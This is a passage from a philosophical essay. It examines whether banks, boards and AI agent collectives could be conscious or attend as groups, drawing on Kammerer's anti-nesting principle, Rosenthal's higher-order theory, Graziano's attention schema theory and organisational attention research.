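Kammerer writes about citizens, but the principle fits auditors even better, because an auditor has to think about the bank to report what it has been assuming. A warehouse employee, by contrast, can count tyres without thinking about the wholesaler as a whole.

Let S be the bank's conscious belief that its property loss will be small. On Rosenthal's theory, the belief is conscious only if the bank has a thought that ascribes the belief to itself. If an auditor supplies this thought, her role seems to require her to represent the bank, as condition (A) demands. Without her or someone in a similar role, nobody would have the thought, so condition (B) also holds. The principle therefore rules out the conscious belief that the bank would otherwise have on higher-order theory.

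This problem affects higher-order theories more than their rivals. Global workspace theory requires a group to broadcast information widely, and staff can pass information on without thinking about the company. Rosenthal's theory requires a thought about the subject itself, so if the subject is a group and a conscious member has the thought, that member must represent the group. A company might avoid this by dividing the work so that no member thinks about the whole. One employee could record the assumption in each loan file, another could tally the records without knowing their purpose, and a program could turn the tally into a sentence about the bank. But somebody who thought about the bank probably designed the process, and it is doubtful that a sentence nobody thinks is a thought.

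Kammerer's principle concerns phenomenal consciousness, so it does not count against a bank's access awareness. The bank can still use an audit finding to reason, report and act.

### Do everyday groups escape?

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, raises three concerns about Kammerer's anti-nesting principle, one of which is that it does not rule out consciousness in every existing group. He cares less about the United States than about the claim that some actual groups are conscious, which the principle allows. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, agrees, and points out that Kammerer can at most exclude groups organised like the United States, which leaves many everyday groups. Kammerer replied in the comments on Schwitzgebel's blog post *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015) that this is an advantage. He thinks group consciousness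 is possible, though not actual, and that a complete theory might need several anti-nesting principles.

Even the United States might escape, because people who talk about the country may not be representing the entity that Schwitzgebel thinks is conscious. That entity has vague boundaries and includes residents, their computers and perhaps their roads, but not unharvested crops, while people who talk about the country may mean the government, the nation or the land. Kammerer doubts that two such different things could both act coherently under one name.

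Schwitzgebel is right that his general claim survives, but this does not help a bank whose awareness is supposed to come from its auditors. Suppose the auditors' "we" refers to the legal company, while the entity that acts on the assumption also includes contractors and pricing software. The principle would then not apply, because the auditors do not represent that entity, but for the same reason their finding would not be a higher-order thought about it. If the finding does refer to the right entity, the principle applies. The groups the principle does not apply to are therefore ones whose members do not need to think about the group, and these are poor candidates for awareness through audits.

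### Members' moods and motives

Schwitzgebel's second concern is that a group's consciousness would depend on details inside its members that make no difference to the group. Leo belongs to a conscious group and manages the video feeds through which it sees part of an ocean trench. On Monday he knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns that it exists and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops work, but continues because he does not want the group to lose sight of the trench. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs this motive. His thought about the group seems to be required only on Wednesday, so the group would lose its experience of the trench that day, even though he handled the feeds the same way all week.

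Kammerer answered an earlier version of this case in the comments on the blog post. He argued that the group's perception depends on much more than one employee's behaviour, including the machines around him and the social arrangements that gave him the job. Some members have to think about the group for all this to work, so the group never had the experience. This answer avoids the flicker, but it gives up the stipulation that the group was conscious on Monday.

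Schwitzgebel's deeper point concerns the word "required". On a loose reading, a mood can start or stop a group's experience, while on a strict reading, condition (A) may never be met. To illustrate the second problem, he imagines replacing the American population with "people" who behave identically but are each made up of smaller people who think about the larger person they form. Kammerer's principle implies that these replacements are not conscious. Yet they do everything citizens do, so no citizen's job strictly requires consciousness.

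Leo can watch the trench without thinking about the group, but an auditor's finding about the bank's assumptions is about the bank whatever her mood or her reasons for writing it, so Leo's problem does not arise for her. The objection about replacements still applies, because her job may require her to represent the bank but not to do so consciously. Schwitzgebel expects every theory in this area to have some odd consequences, so he does not reject a theory for having one. The oddity counts against Kammerer mainly because Kammerer presents the principle as intuitive.

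### Is the principle ad hoc?

Kammerer defends the principle with a version of Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more than an explanation needs. People regard a puppet as not conscious because the puppeteer's mind explains its movements. Similarly, he argues, we shouldn't consider a country conscious if its citizens' minds explain what it does. He concedes that some arbitrariness remains, but thinks every theory of consciousness has some.

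Schwitzgebel's third concern is that this defence proves too much or too little. Cells could in principle explain everything a person does, and particles could explain how a baseball breaks a window, but few people conclude that persons or baseballs do nothing. Schwitzgebel asks what would justify limiting Kammerer's rule to explanations that appeal to minds. Group explanations can also be simpler. For example, saying that an army landed at a certain beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital is far shorter than describing every private's motives.

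Of the three concerns, this one most weakens the principle as a law about which things are conscious. Kammerer admitted in the blog comments that his answer to it was probably less convincing than one could wish. But a more modest version of his idea is well justified. The puppet's movements would be evidence of a mind if nothing else explained them, but not once we see the puppeteer. A person's cells do not undermine the evidence for her mind in this way, because they don't have the thoughts that her words express. An auditor does have the thought that her finding expresses, so the finding would read the same whether or not the bank had any experience of its own. On this reading, conscious members do not prevent a group from being conscious, but they make its statements about itself weak evidence that it is.

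### Pettit's statue

Pettit answers "yes and no" to the question of whether a group is a distinct site of awareness, and he compares the group to a statue and its molecules. A statue is nothing more than molecules in a certain arrangement, yet it has a shape that no molecule has, and it can keep that shape when some of its molecules change. On this view, auditors' thoughts don't compete with the bank's awareness, just as molecules don't compete with a statue, so Pettit doesn't need Kammerer's simplicity rule.

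The "yes" can cover different kinds of consciousness. Schwitzgebel argues for a separate stream of experience, which he contrasts in *Flavors of Group Consciousness* with the milder kind of consciousness that Pettit seems to have in mind. A group could have Pettit's coawareness, in which members attend together to the group's judgements, without having such a stream.

A finding can also belong to the group in a stronger sense than the statue example suggests. Suppose three auditors vote separately on whether the bank has been relying on each of the three assumptions behind its small expected loss. As with the three executives' votes on the assumptions themselves, the majority votes can combine into a report that no auditor believes. If the board accepts the report and changes the bank's lending, the bank has a representation of its own beliefs that none of the auditors shares.

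Here the awareness is more plausibly the group's, at least in the functional sense. Kammerer's principle might still imply that the bank has no experience, because each auditor had to think about the bank in order to vote. By contrast, when one director works out the bank's mistake and the others agree, the insight is hers, and the group adds little except its authority to act.

### AI collectives with members that are not conscious

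Condition (A) requires a part with conscious mental states. If the agents in an AI collective are not conscious, no agent meets the condition and the principle does not exclude the collective. The lead agent in the migraine team may record what the team has been assuming about the drug and then change the plan. An auditor may do the same for a bank. If both groups otherwise met Rosenthal's conditions, the team could be aware of its belief but the bank could not, solely because its auditor was conscious.

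This removes an obstacle for the AI team but does not show that the team is conscious. The team would still need a belief of its own and a suitable thought about that belief. If the agents are themselves conscious, the principle applies to them as it does to people.

The boundary between members and group may also be less clear in AI systems. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes an "ancillary mind", modelled on a system in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, that falls between a group of communicating individuals and a single mind spread over several places. Some of its processes might be neither definitely introspection nor definitely communication. Agents that exchange only written messages are closer to a communicating group. If engineers let them share memory and internal activations, there might be no definite answer to whether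 a report belonged to one agent or to the collective.

### Replacing an audit department

Suppose that the bank's audit department has ten employees, and each month the bank replaces one of them with a software agent. Each agent reads the files its predecessor read and writes findings of the same quality. The board asks the same questions about the findings and changes the bank's lending as often as before. Assume that the agents are not conscious and that the auditors' work is the only work that could meet Kammerer's conditions. (Real directors also think about the bank, so they might keep it excluded until software replaced them too.)

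In the first month, conscious people do the thinking about the bank, so the principle seems to rule out the bank experiencing its own beliefs. By the end of the tenth month, nobody in the department is conscious and the principle no longer rules this out, although the bank's reports and decisions have not changed. The bank would have become a candidate for self-awareness because it dismissed the conscious employees who had been thinking about it.

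The bank would also have to become eligible for awareness at some point. After nine months one person is left. If the agents could absorb her work, the bank would not depend on her thoughts, so condition (B) would fail and the bank would be eligible before she left. She would still be indispensable if the agents were too busy, and the bank would still be excluded. Its awareness could then depend on the size of the department's backlog. Groups can often spare a member. To illustrate a point of List's, Kramer imagines a board of nine that replaces one director with a machine that votes at random, and supposes that the board would get along fairly well.

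Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that the number of conscious subjects need not be a definite whole number. If so, there may be no particular month in which the bank gains awareness, and in the middle months there may be no definite answer as to whether it is aware. This removes the sudden change, but the bank's status would still change over the whole period for no reason visible in its organisation.

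On a strict reading of condition (A), the principle treats the bank the same way from beginning to end. If an auditor's work requires a functional property that is sufficient for conscious thoughts about the bank, then software that really does the work has that property and is conscious too, contrary to the assumption. In that case the principle excludes the bank throughout, along with any AI collective in which an agent has to do the same work. If the work does not require such a property, the human auditors' consciousness was never necessary, and the principle does not exclude the bank even in the first month. The organisms in Block's story leave their host conscious for much the same reason, since a neuron could do what they do.

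The contrast between a firm and an AI collective therefore holds only if we read "requires" loosely, so that it is enough for this particular person to do the job by thinking consciously. That reading also makes the group's experience come and go with Leo's mood. If we read "requires" strictly, a firm and an AI collective with the same monitoring get the same answer, though nobody knows whether an auditor's work requires consciousness.

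What kind of members a group has still affects the evidence. A conscious auditor writes "we realise that we were wrong" because she has realised it herself, whereas a language model may write it only because people do. In both cases an investigator learns more from what happens to the finding afterwards, for example whether the bank or the team still uses it to correct its plans once the auditor or agent who wrote it has gone.

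## What counts as a group's attention?

An attention schema is a model of attention, so a group can have one only if it has attention to model. People already talk as though groups have attention. List thinks it makes sense to ask what a group agent attends to or fails to attend to, and gives the example of an organisation that turns its attention to a scandal and adopts a new code of conduct to clean itself up. The organisation's directors may each have worried about the scandal, they may have discussed it together, or its procedures may have put the scandal ahead of other business. Each of these could count as the group's attention, but they don't fit attention schema theory equally well.

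### Competition between signals

The theory treats attention as strengthening some signals while weakening others, an idea it takes from a neuroscience account called biased competition. According to *The Attention Schema Theory*, the senses deliver far more information than the brain can process in depth, so signals compete at every stage, starting in the eye, and those that win have more influence on what the person does.

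A sudden noise can win the competition from the bottom up, just because it is intense, but its advantage is brief. A current goal can strengthen a signal from the top down, and this effect can last much longer. In this theory, "attention" covers the whole process, though some researchers use the word only for top-down control. *A conceptual framework for consciousness* (Graziano, 2022) also includes attention to thoughts, memories and emotions.

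A signal can be available without being attended to. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, describe an experiment in which people counted the passes in a basketball video and half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. *Attention*, a taxonomy of definitions, uses the same case to argue that attention can't just mean access, because the gorilla's image must have reached the participants' eyes. It suggests a more useful definition, that people attend to whatever gets more processing than its rivals.

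To find attention in a group, an investigator needs to find matters that compete for something limited. Those that get more of it at the expense of others must also have more influence on what the group decides, does and remembers. In 2012, JPMorgan had access to its limit breaches much as the participants had access to the gorilla, since people in the bank had the reports but the bank did not revise its view of the portfolio.

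### Attention and broadcasting

Selecting a matter is different from telling everyone about it. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes both steps in global workspace theory. The workspace can hold only a little information at a time, so selective attention governs what enters it. The workspace then broadcasts that information to the rest of the system.

Broadcasting and attention can occur separately in a company. If the chief executive emails 20,000 employees about fire safety and they read the message and return to work, the company has broadcast the matter without attending to it. If six investigators spend three months on one supplier, with priority access to the company's lawyers and laboratory, the company may be attending to the supplier although hardly anyone else has heard of the case.

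Graziano ties attention more closely to the global workspace. In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024) he calls them "inseparable phenomena", because attention lifts information to the highest levels of processing, where it can affect much of the brain. But he also says that attention works at many levels, including early visual areas, so a signal could presumably win a competition there without reaching the highest levels. The distinction between winning a competition and being broadcast matters more in companies, because email makes it easy to send all staff a message that may not have beaten any others, while a signal that reaches most of the brain has usually beaten many.

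### What members attend to, alone and together

The simplest candidate for a group's attention is the sum of what its members attend to, but this sum describes the members, as an averaged staff survey does. If 900 of a company's 1,000 employees spend Monday morning thinking about a football final, football takes up most of the members' attention, but it isn't competing with loans or suppliers for a place in the company's plans. The sum can also hide gaps in the group's attention. Two hundred loan officers may each study their own property loans carefully while nobody at the bank weighs property lending against its other risks. In that case the bank isn't attending to property lending, even though many of its employees are.

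People attend jointly when they attend to the same thing and each knows that the others are doing so. Zhao and colleagues describe how someone may signal an intention to share attention by looking from an object to another person and back. The visible whites of human eyes make such glances easy to follow. Directors who discuss a slide together attend to it jointly, which may help them decide what to do about it.

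But joint attention consists of states of individuals, so it need not create a group agent, any more than carrying a piano together does. Strangers who watch smoke rise from a building together do not become a group that attends to the fire. A group can also select something without joint attention. For example, a bank could give its property risk priority over all other work, and analysts in three cities could then spend a year on separate parts of it without ever meeting.

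### Selection by the organisation

The remaining candidate is selection by the organisation itself, which can happen in several ways:

| Mechanism | What is scarce | How one matter gains at another's expense |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Minutes in a meeting | Early items overrun, and late ones get the time that is left |
| Budget | Money and staff hours | Ten analysts who study property are not available to study fraud |
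| Reporting line | Access to senior people | A safety manager who reports to the chief executive gets a hearing that one three levels down does not |
| Escalation rule | The right to interrupt | A loss above $10 million goes to the board that day, and smaller losses wait for the quarterly report |

A budget directs a company's attention from the top down, since it favours whatever serves the company's current goals. An escalation rule lets a large loss capture attention from the bottom up, as a sudden noise captures a person's.

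The idea that structure directs attention goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who published *Administrative Behavior* in 1947. People can consider only a few matters at once, so nobody can weigh every option open to a large firm. In Simon's account, an organisation therefore divides a broad goal into narrower ones and gives each unit its own. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, describe how the Carnegie school, the tradition that grew from his work, treats hierarchy and the design of tasks as "attention-directors". A fraud team, for example, attends to fraud without having to decide to do so each day. But a problem that falls between two units may get no attention, even when everyone in both is working hard.

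In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) developed this tradition into a theory of why firms act as they do. Decision-makers act on the issues and answers they focus on, and their focus depends on their situation. The firm's rules, resources and relationships shape that situation by bringing certain people, issues and answers together in certain meetings and procedures.

The answers a procedure offers matter as well as the issues it raises. A bank's limit procedure typically gives managers two answers to a breach, cutting the exposure or approving the excess. In January 2012 JPMorgan's managers chose the second. A procedure that also required them to ask whether the bank's view of the portfolio was wrong might have directed their attention elsewhere.

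Ocasio's theory leaves it unclear whether the attention belongs to the firm or to its decision-makers. He describes how firms channel their decision-makers' attention, which suggests that people attend and the firm steers them. A review by Brielmaier and Friesl (2022), *The attention-based view*, likewise refers to managerial attention. But Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, define strategy as the pattern of organisational attention, which implies that the organisation itself attends. Some of this difference is only a choice of words, since an agenda has no effect until people follow it. The substantive question is whether the members' own interests or the organisation's structure determines which matters get attention.

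Ocasio's later article *Attention to Attention* takes the distinction between top-down and bottom-up attention from neuroscience and separates three varieties of attention in organisations. Attentional perspective is top-down, attentional engagement combines both directions, and attentional selection is the outcome. Biased competition covers all three, but selection is the easiest to look for in a company because it shows up in schedules and budgets.

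A firm may also select several things at once. In *An Attention-Based Theory of Strategy Formulation*, Ocasio and Joseph (2005) describe strategy-making as fragmented and contested, with several focuses of attention, and trace this to networks of operational and governance channels that are sometimes only loosely connected. A bank's trading floor and its board, for example, may focus on different risks on the same day. This need not rule out group attention, since Graziano describes human attention as graded and highly distributed. But if the trading floor and the board never compete for staff, money or time, it is more accurate to say that each of them attends than that the bank does.

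### Measuring a firm's attention

Researchers can't observe a firm's attention directly, so they look for traces of it in documents such as the annual letter to shareholders. One method is to measure attention to a topic by the share of the letter's sentences that are about it. If 10 of the 200 sentences in a bank's letter are about property one year and 50 of 200 are the next, the share has risen from 5 to 25 per cent.

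The figure is easy to compare across firms and years, but executives write these letters for investors. A chief executive who wants to reassure them may write at length about a risk that hardly anyone at the bank is working on. The letter may also reflect the chief executive's own interests, and so measure only one member's attention. Minutes of meetings and records of staff hours are harder to obtain but are more direct evidence of the competition.

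Cai and colleagues, in the *British Journal of Management*, study firms' attention by comparing configurations (combinations of factors) rather than one factor at a time. They argue that this can capture stable patterns in normal conditions and trace sudden changes of focus in extreme ones. We would expect sudden changes if a shock could win a competition for the firm's attention from the bottom up. But a shock also alarms managers individually, so a sudden change alone doesn't show whether the firm's structure or its members' worries redirected the firm.

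### Tokens, messages and subtasks

Developers of an AI collective can count things that an investigator of a company has to estimate. Suppose the team of agents researching whether a drug prevents migraines has a limit of 900,000 tokens, and the lead agent's subagents use 600,000 on the drug's benefits, 200,000 on side effects and 100,000 on its use in children. By the taxonomy's standard of relative processing, the team attends mostly to benefits.

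However, token counts cover only part of what the theory means by attention. The subagent working on benefits could spend 400,000 tokens looking for a trial that doesn't exist, with no effect on the team's conclusions. The developers would also have to trace which findings changed the plan or the report. Message counts have the same limitation, because a message broadcast to every agent may change nobody's work.

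Competition also requires scarcity. If the developers pay for as many subagents as the lead agent wants, research on side effects takes nothing away from research on benefits. The subagents' reports may then compete for space in the lead agent's context window. If that window holds 200,000 tokens and twenty subagents each return a report of 15,000, the reports total 300,000 tokens and cannot all fit.

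How the team divides its subtasks may show only what the lead agent attends to. If that agent alone assigns one subagent to side effects and five to benefits, one member has made the selection. A rule in the harness gives clearer evidence of selection by the organisation. If the harness doubled the token budget of any subagent whose findings contradicted another's, contradictions would get more processing even though no agent had decided to prioritise them.

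Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, describe attention as "a dynamic prioritization regime rather than a static filter". By this standard, a fixed division of tokens would be a weak candidate for group attention, however unequal it was, and a team's shift of tokens to side effects after a report of liver damage in one trial would be a better one. Normandale and colleagues also discuss experiments in which agents cooperate better when they receive a signal showing their own and other agents' attention, and they suggest that this may help agents attend jointly. But joint attention would still belong to the agents, as it belongs to the directors.

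### The attention layers inside a language model

Language models contain components called attention layers, which are easy to confuse with the attention of a collective. Most of these models are transformers, and each attention layer in a transformer works out how much every part of the input should affect the processing of every other part. The standard formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

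The layer compares a query (Q) for the word it is processing with a key (K) for each word in the input. This gives each word a relevance score, which the layer divides by √d, where d is the length of the keys. The softmax function turns the scaled scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so more weight on one word leaves less for the others. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then adds up the words' values (V), which carry their content, in those proportions.

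Researchers disagree about how much this resembles human attention. Chandaria and colleagues say that an attentional mechanism is arguably already present in current language models. Zhao and colleagues accept that transformers select, but point out that human attention copes with limited capacity by moving from one thing to another, whereas a transformer can process its whole input in parallel. They also say that goals guide human attention, whereas a transformer's attention weights depend only on training and input. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because a prompt that states a goal is part of the input and can change the weights.

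Neither answer would settle the question about a collective, because an attention layer weighs only the text that one agent is processing. If one subagent reads a trial of the drug's benefits while another reads a study of its side effects, neither subagent's layers weigh the two against each other, even if both are copies of one model. The lead agent may have every subagent's report in its context window, but it weighs them as one member of the team, as a chairman does when he reads the board papers alone. The answer could change if engineers let agents share internal activations, because a single layer might then weigh the states of several agents against one another.

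### Moving the safety report

An investigator can test for group-level attention by changing the group's structure, keeping the members' own interests the same, and checking whether the group selects something different. If the members' interests alone decided what the group attends to, its selection would stay the same.

Suppose a chemical company's board meets for three hours and takes the safety report last. Before each meeting, the directors privately rank the six agenda items by importance, and they usually put safety fourth. Earlier items run over, so safety gets about 8 minutes. The chairman then moves the safety report to the start, which leaves acquisitions last. The directors still rank safety fourth, but it now gets 35 minutes, while acquisitions falls from 40 minutes to 13. The directors' interests do not explain this change.

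The extra minutes alone are not enough to count as attention, because the directors could listen politely to the report for 35 minutes and then make the same decision they would have made after 8. The investigator would also check whether the board asks for more information about safety, funds more repairs or returns to the subject at later meetings.

The test could also mislead if the chairman moved the report because an accident had already alarmed the directors. To rule this out, the board could draw the order of its agenda by lot for a year. Hearing more about safety may also make the directors care more about it, so the investigator should keep asking for their rankings. If safety rises to second place in those rankings but still drops back to 8 minutes whenever it comes last on the agenda, then the agenda affects how long the board spends on safety independently of the directors' interests.

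The change probably works entirely through individuals, since directors are fresher in the first hour and more patient with whatever comes first. That doesn't rule out group attention, because competition in a brain also works entirely through neurons. The test depends on whether one can predict the outcome from what the directors care about, without knowing the order of the agenda. On some boards one could, because the directors read the papers in their own order and raise whatever worries them most. Moving the report will then change nothing, and the board's attention will follow its members' interests.

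The test is too easy to pass by itself. A supermarket that moves chocolate to the entrance may sell more of it without any change in its customers' tastes. The structure has changed what the shoppers select, but the shoppers are not a group agent. The test therefore applies only to a group that already has beliefs or goals of its own, and the matter selected has to affect those beliefs or goals.

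Developers can run the test more cleanly on an AI team, because they can keep the same models and prompts and repeat the same task many times. They could change the harness so that the subagent working on side effects gets the largest token budget, then check whether the team's plans and conclusions change. Telling the agents that side effects matter would confound the test, because it would give them a new interest.

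If the lead agent makes every important choice, however, changing the order of reports may only show how that agent reads. Developers could replace it with a different model and run the test again. A company can make the same comparison more slowly, as directors retire. If safety still gets its 35 minutes under an entirely new board that also ranks it fourth, the agenda explains this better than any director's preferences do.

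## Does the group keep a model of its own attention?

The chemical company's board spent more time on safety when the safety report came first on the agenda, but the directors may never have noticed that the order was directing their attention. Under attention schema theory, a group that attends selectively is aware only if it also has a model of its own attention.

### What the model must contain

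Graziano's papers concern brains and single machines, so applying them to groups is an inference. They support five conditions:

1. The model represents attention itself, and doesn't just list the things that receive it.
2. It describes the current state of attention and changes when that state changes.
3. It predicts how attention will shift and how its state will affect decisions, memory and behaviour.
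4. It helps the system control its attention.
5. It leaves out the mechanism, so a system that consults the model describes itself as having an awareness without physical properties.

Graziano and Webb, in *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, explain the need for a model of attention by imagining a robot that looks at an apple. If the robot has only a model of the apple, it can say that an apple is there. If engineers add a model of the robot itself, it can also describe its height and its taste in music. But it can't answer a question about its mental relationship to the apple until they add a model of its attention. A company with a register of suppliers and a chart of its own departments is like the robot before this last addition, because neither document records which supplier the company is attending to.

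The model must also work without deliberation. Graziano says it is as automatic as the brain's representation of colour. When a person looks away from the apple, the part of the model that represents her attention to it disappears, and her brain rebuilds that part when she looks back. Graziano and Webb add that the robot's ability to talk is only a convenience for the people who question it, and that something more like a rat could have the same schema. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano accepts that his theory is higher-order but denies that the model is an explicit thought.

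This requirement is demanding for a company. A director who says "we are spending too much time on the scandal" has an explicit thought, which might help to meet Rosenthal's conditions, but Graziano's theory requires something closer to a planning system that updates itself whether or not anyone is thinking about it.

### Do models of attention improve control?

The argument for an attention schema relies on a principle from control engineering, that a good controller contains a model of what it controls. *The Attention Schema Theory* gives the example of controlling airflow in a building. A ventilation system that can predict how air will move through the rooms can adjust before they get too hot.

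In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (2021), Wilterson and Graziano tested whether the same is true of attention. As *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) describes the design, an agent learned by trial and reward to track a ball in a noisy environment and move a paddle to catch it. Its attention was a spotlight with a position and a size. Some agents had a built-in attention schema that explicitly encoded the spotlight's position and size, and others had none. The 2021 paper reports that an agent was impaired at learning the task when the researchers removed its schema before training.

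The result supports the claim that a controller benefits from information about the state of attention. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Graziano's account, because the researchers supplied that information themselves and it consisted of only a position and a size. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* reports that an agent without a built-in schema, when given additional resources, learned by itself to use them to track its attention better. A company might similarly come to track its attention without anyone having planned it, for example if managers kept adjusting a timetable that had gone wrong.

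*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) tries to give a single transformer an attention schema by adding a module. Its hypothesis is that inputs fall into groups, each with its own pattern of attention, and it treats the internal codes that link inputs to patterns as attention schemas. But a code can select a pattern without describing it. To establish that the codes model attention, researchers would have to show that the codes also carry information about what the pattern does or how it will change.

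Experts disagree about whether language models already have something like an attention schema. Chandaria and colleagues find nothing in current transformers that models the attention process and feeds back to influence it. Normandale and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that the largest models can monitor and adjust their attention during a task. Both could be right, since a language model might adjust its attention in response to a prompt without having a lasting representation of how its attention works.

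Graziano cites experiments in which a faint image draws people's attention although they report seeing nothing. They can't sustain attention on the image when they need it for a task, suppress attention to it when it distracts them, or learn to shift attention away from it in a particular direction. He concludes that awareness is necessary for the control of attention. A critic could answer that these images are at the threshold of detection, and that a weak signal might make the image harder to see and attention to it harder to control, without one failure causing the other.

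If Graziano's theory is right and extends to groups, it predicts that a matter could take up much of a company's time without appearing in the company's picture of what it is doing, and that the company would then find it hard to limit that time.

### Do they help agents predict one another?

Graziano thinks people also use the schema to model other people's attention. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* predicts that artificial agents can use their own schemas to infer what other agents are attending to and so coordinate better with them. Liu and colleagues tested this by training groups of networks on visual tasks that required coordination. Networks that had learned to predict their own attention did better.

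In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) looked for the source of the benefit. They trained transformer-based networks to sort pictures into two classes, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also had a schema, which means they learned to predict their own attention. Training gave this prediction 5 per cent of the weight and picture sorting 95 per cent.

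The researchers then recorded the attention patterns of one network, the sender, and shuffled half of them. A second network, the receiver, had to learn to tell the genuine patterns from the shuffled ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

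Accuracy rose by about 2 to 10 percentage points when the receiver had an attention schema and by about 18 to 26 when the sender had one. The schema therefore mainly made a network easier for others to read. Farrell and colleagues connect this with a study by Premakumar and colleagues, in which networks that learned to predict their own internal states also made those states simpler and more regular.

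The schema module in Farrell's networks both predicted the network's attention and edited it, by switching off some of the attention scores. The editing is another possible explanation, because a pattern with many zeros may be easier to distinguish from a shuffled copy than an unedited pattern is. The networks without a schema had neither the prediction nor the editing, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

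A second experiment tested whether the schema helped simply by making the networks more complex. Networks with and without schemas learned a new picture task equally well, which suggests that the benefit is specific to judging attention. Farrell and colleagues advise caution because the test had little power to detect a difference.

In the third experiment, two networks took turns colouring the same image together. On each turn both chose pixels at once, without knowing the other's choice, and shared a reward:

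reward = (0.5 × newly coloured pixels) ÷ (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels).

A turn with 100 new pixels and no overlap would earn 50, while the same turn with 10 overlapping pixels would earn about 2.8. Networks therefore benefited from predicting where their partners would colour. Over 15 repetitions, pairs in which both networks had a schema averaged 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76.

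In the mixed pairs, the network without the schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner, which had the schema, coloured only a few. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner had become predictable, so the other network could safely colour around it. Cooperation improved because one member modelled itself, and neither network needed to represent what the pair as a whole was attending to.

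Normandale and colleagues cite four studies to support their claim that attention schemas have consistently improved cooperation in artificial networks, but only two of them provide evidence about cooperation. Those two, by Liu and colleagues and by Farrell and colleagues, used the same basic design for the schema. The other two, the ball-catching experiment and its 2024 follow-up, studied how an agent controls its own attention.

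A more recent method, presented in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), gives each agent a map of what its partner attended to one step earlier, as an extra layer of its own image. The method first converts the map to the receiving agent's frame, because the two agents' frames are arranged differently. Training then rewards the agents for focusing on the same relevant objects, so that each learns to take account of its partner's focus. An agent may learn to predict its partner's next focus from the recorded map, but the design doesn't require a model of the pair's attention, so good teamwork would not show that the pair had one.

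### A record, a reading and a prediction

An invented example shows how recording attention differs from modelling it. Suppose a company is dealing with a scandal, and the board wants it to take up 30 per cent of management time, which leaves the rest for running the business. The scandal's share next month is

x(next) = 0.8x + 0.2u + 0.03,

where x is this month's share and u is the share the board assigns. The first term is large because inquiries and meetings that are already under way tend to continue. The 0.03 is a drift that nobody assigned, made up of journalists' calls and lawyers' requests. The share starts at 30 per cent.

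| What the board does | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assigns 30% (u = 0.30) | 33.0% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 45% |
| Corrects from a dashboard (u = 0.60 − x) | 33.0% | 34.8% | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| Allows for the drift (u = 0.15) | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30% |

Setting x(next) equal to x gives the final figures, x = u + 0.15. The scandal's share always settles 15 percentage points above the share the board assigns, so a board that assigns 30 per cent ends up with 45. The board may receive an accurate time-use report every month, but the report is only a record if nobody acts on it.

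The second board responds to the dashboard, so when it shows 33 per cent, the board assigns 27. This halves the error but doesn't remove it, because the board corrects only when there is an error. If the share returned to 30 per cent, the board would assign 30 again and the drift would resume. The third board works out from how the company's attention behaves that the drift adds 15 points, so it assigns 15 per cent to compensate.

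Hitting the target does not prove that a board has a model. Suppose another board cuts the assigned share a little every month the reading is too high and raises it a little when the reading is too low. The reading will eventually settle at 30 per cent, with an assigned share of 15, even if nobody on the board knows about the drift. The board can't use the 15 per cent to anticipate anything, though a control engineer might say that it has come to encode the drift.

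The difference appears when a disturbance is predictable. Suppose a parliamentary hearing next month will raise the drift from 0.03 to 0.05. The board that understands the drift can cut the assigned share to 5 per cent in advance and stay at 30 per cent. The board that found 15 per cent by trial and error rises to 32 per cent before it starts correcting. An investigator should therefore look at what a group does before a predictable disturbance.

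Even the third board has only a partial schema. The equation represents the state of the company's attention to one matter, predicts how that attention will change and helps control it. It also simplifies heavily, using a single number to stand for hundreds of phone calls. But it omits the consequences of attention, so the board would need to add, for example, that managers postpone decisions about new products whenever the scandal takes more than 40 per cent of their time.

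The first board illustrates the failure that Graziano's theory predicts for people. Its plans show the scandal taking 30 per cent of the company's attention, but the actual share is 45 per cent. If the board relies on the plans, the company's picture of its own attention misses the difference, and the company can't bring the share down.

### Reports, agendas, heat maps, schedulers and orchestrators

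Researchers have tested attention schemas in brains and neural networks, so judgements about companies and AI teams are inferences. The table sorts five candidates by what they normally do.

| Candidate | What it represents | Does it predict shifts in attention? | Does it help control attention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-use report | Where staff hours went | No | Only if planners use it |
| Agenda plan | The order and length of items | Only if the planner allows for overruns | Yes |
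| Risk heat map | How likely and how harmful each risk is | No | Indirectly |
| Scheduler | Jobs, priorities and machine time | Often | Yes |
| Orchestrator's plan | Subtasks, budgets and progress | It can | Yes |

A risk heat map is a grid with likelihood on one axis and harm on the other, usually colored from green for the mildest risks to red for the worst. It may draw managers' attention to a red risk, but it represents the risks and not the attention. It would come closer to a model of attention if it also showed the hours managers spend on each risk, since they could then see when a green risk was taking most of their time. That would still only be a record of their attention, and a model would also need to forecast it.

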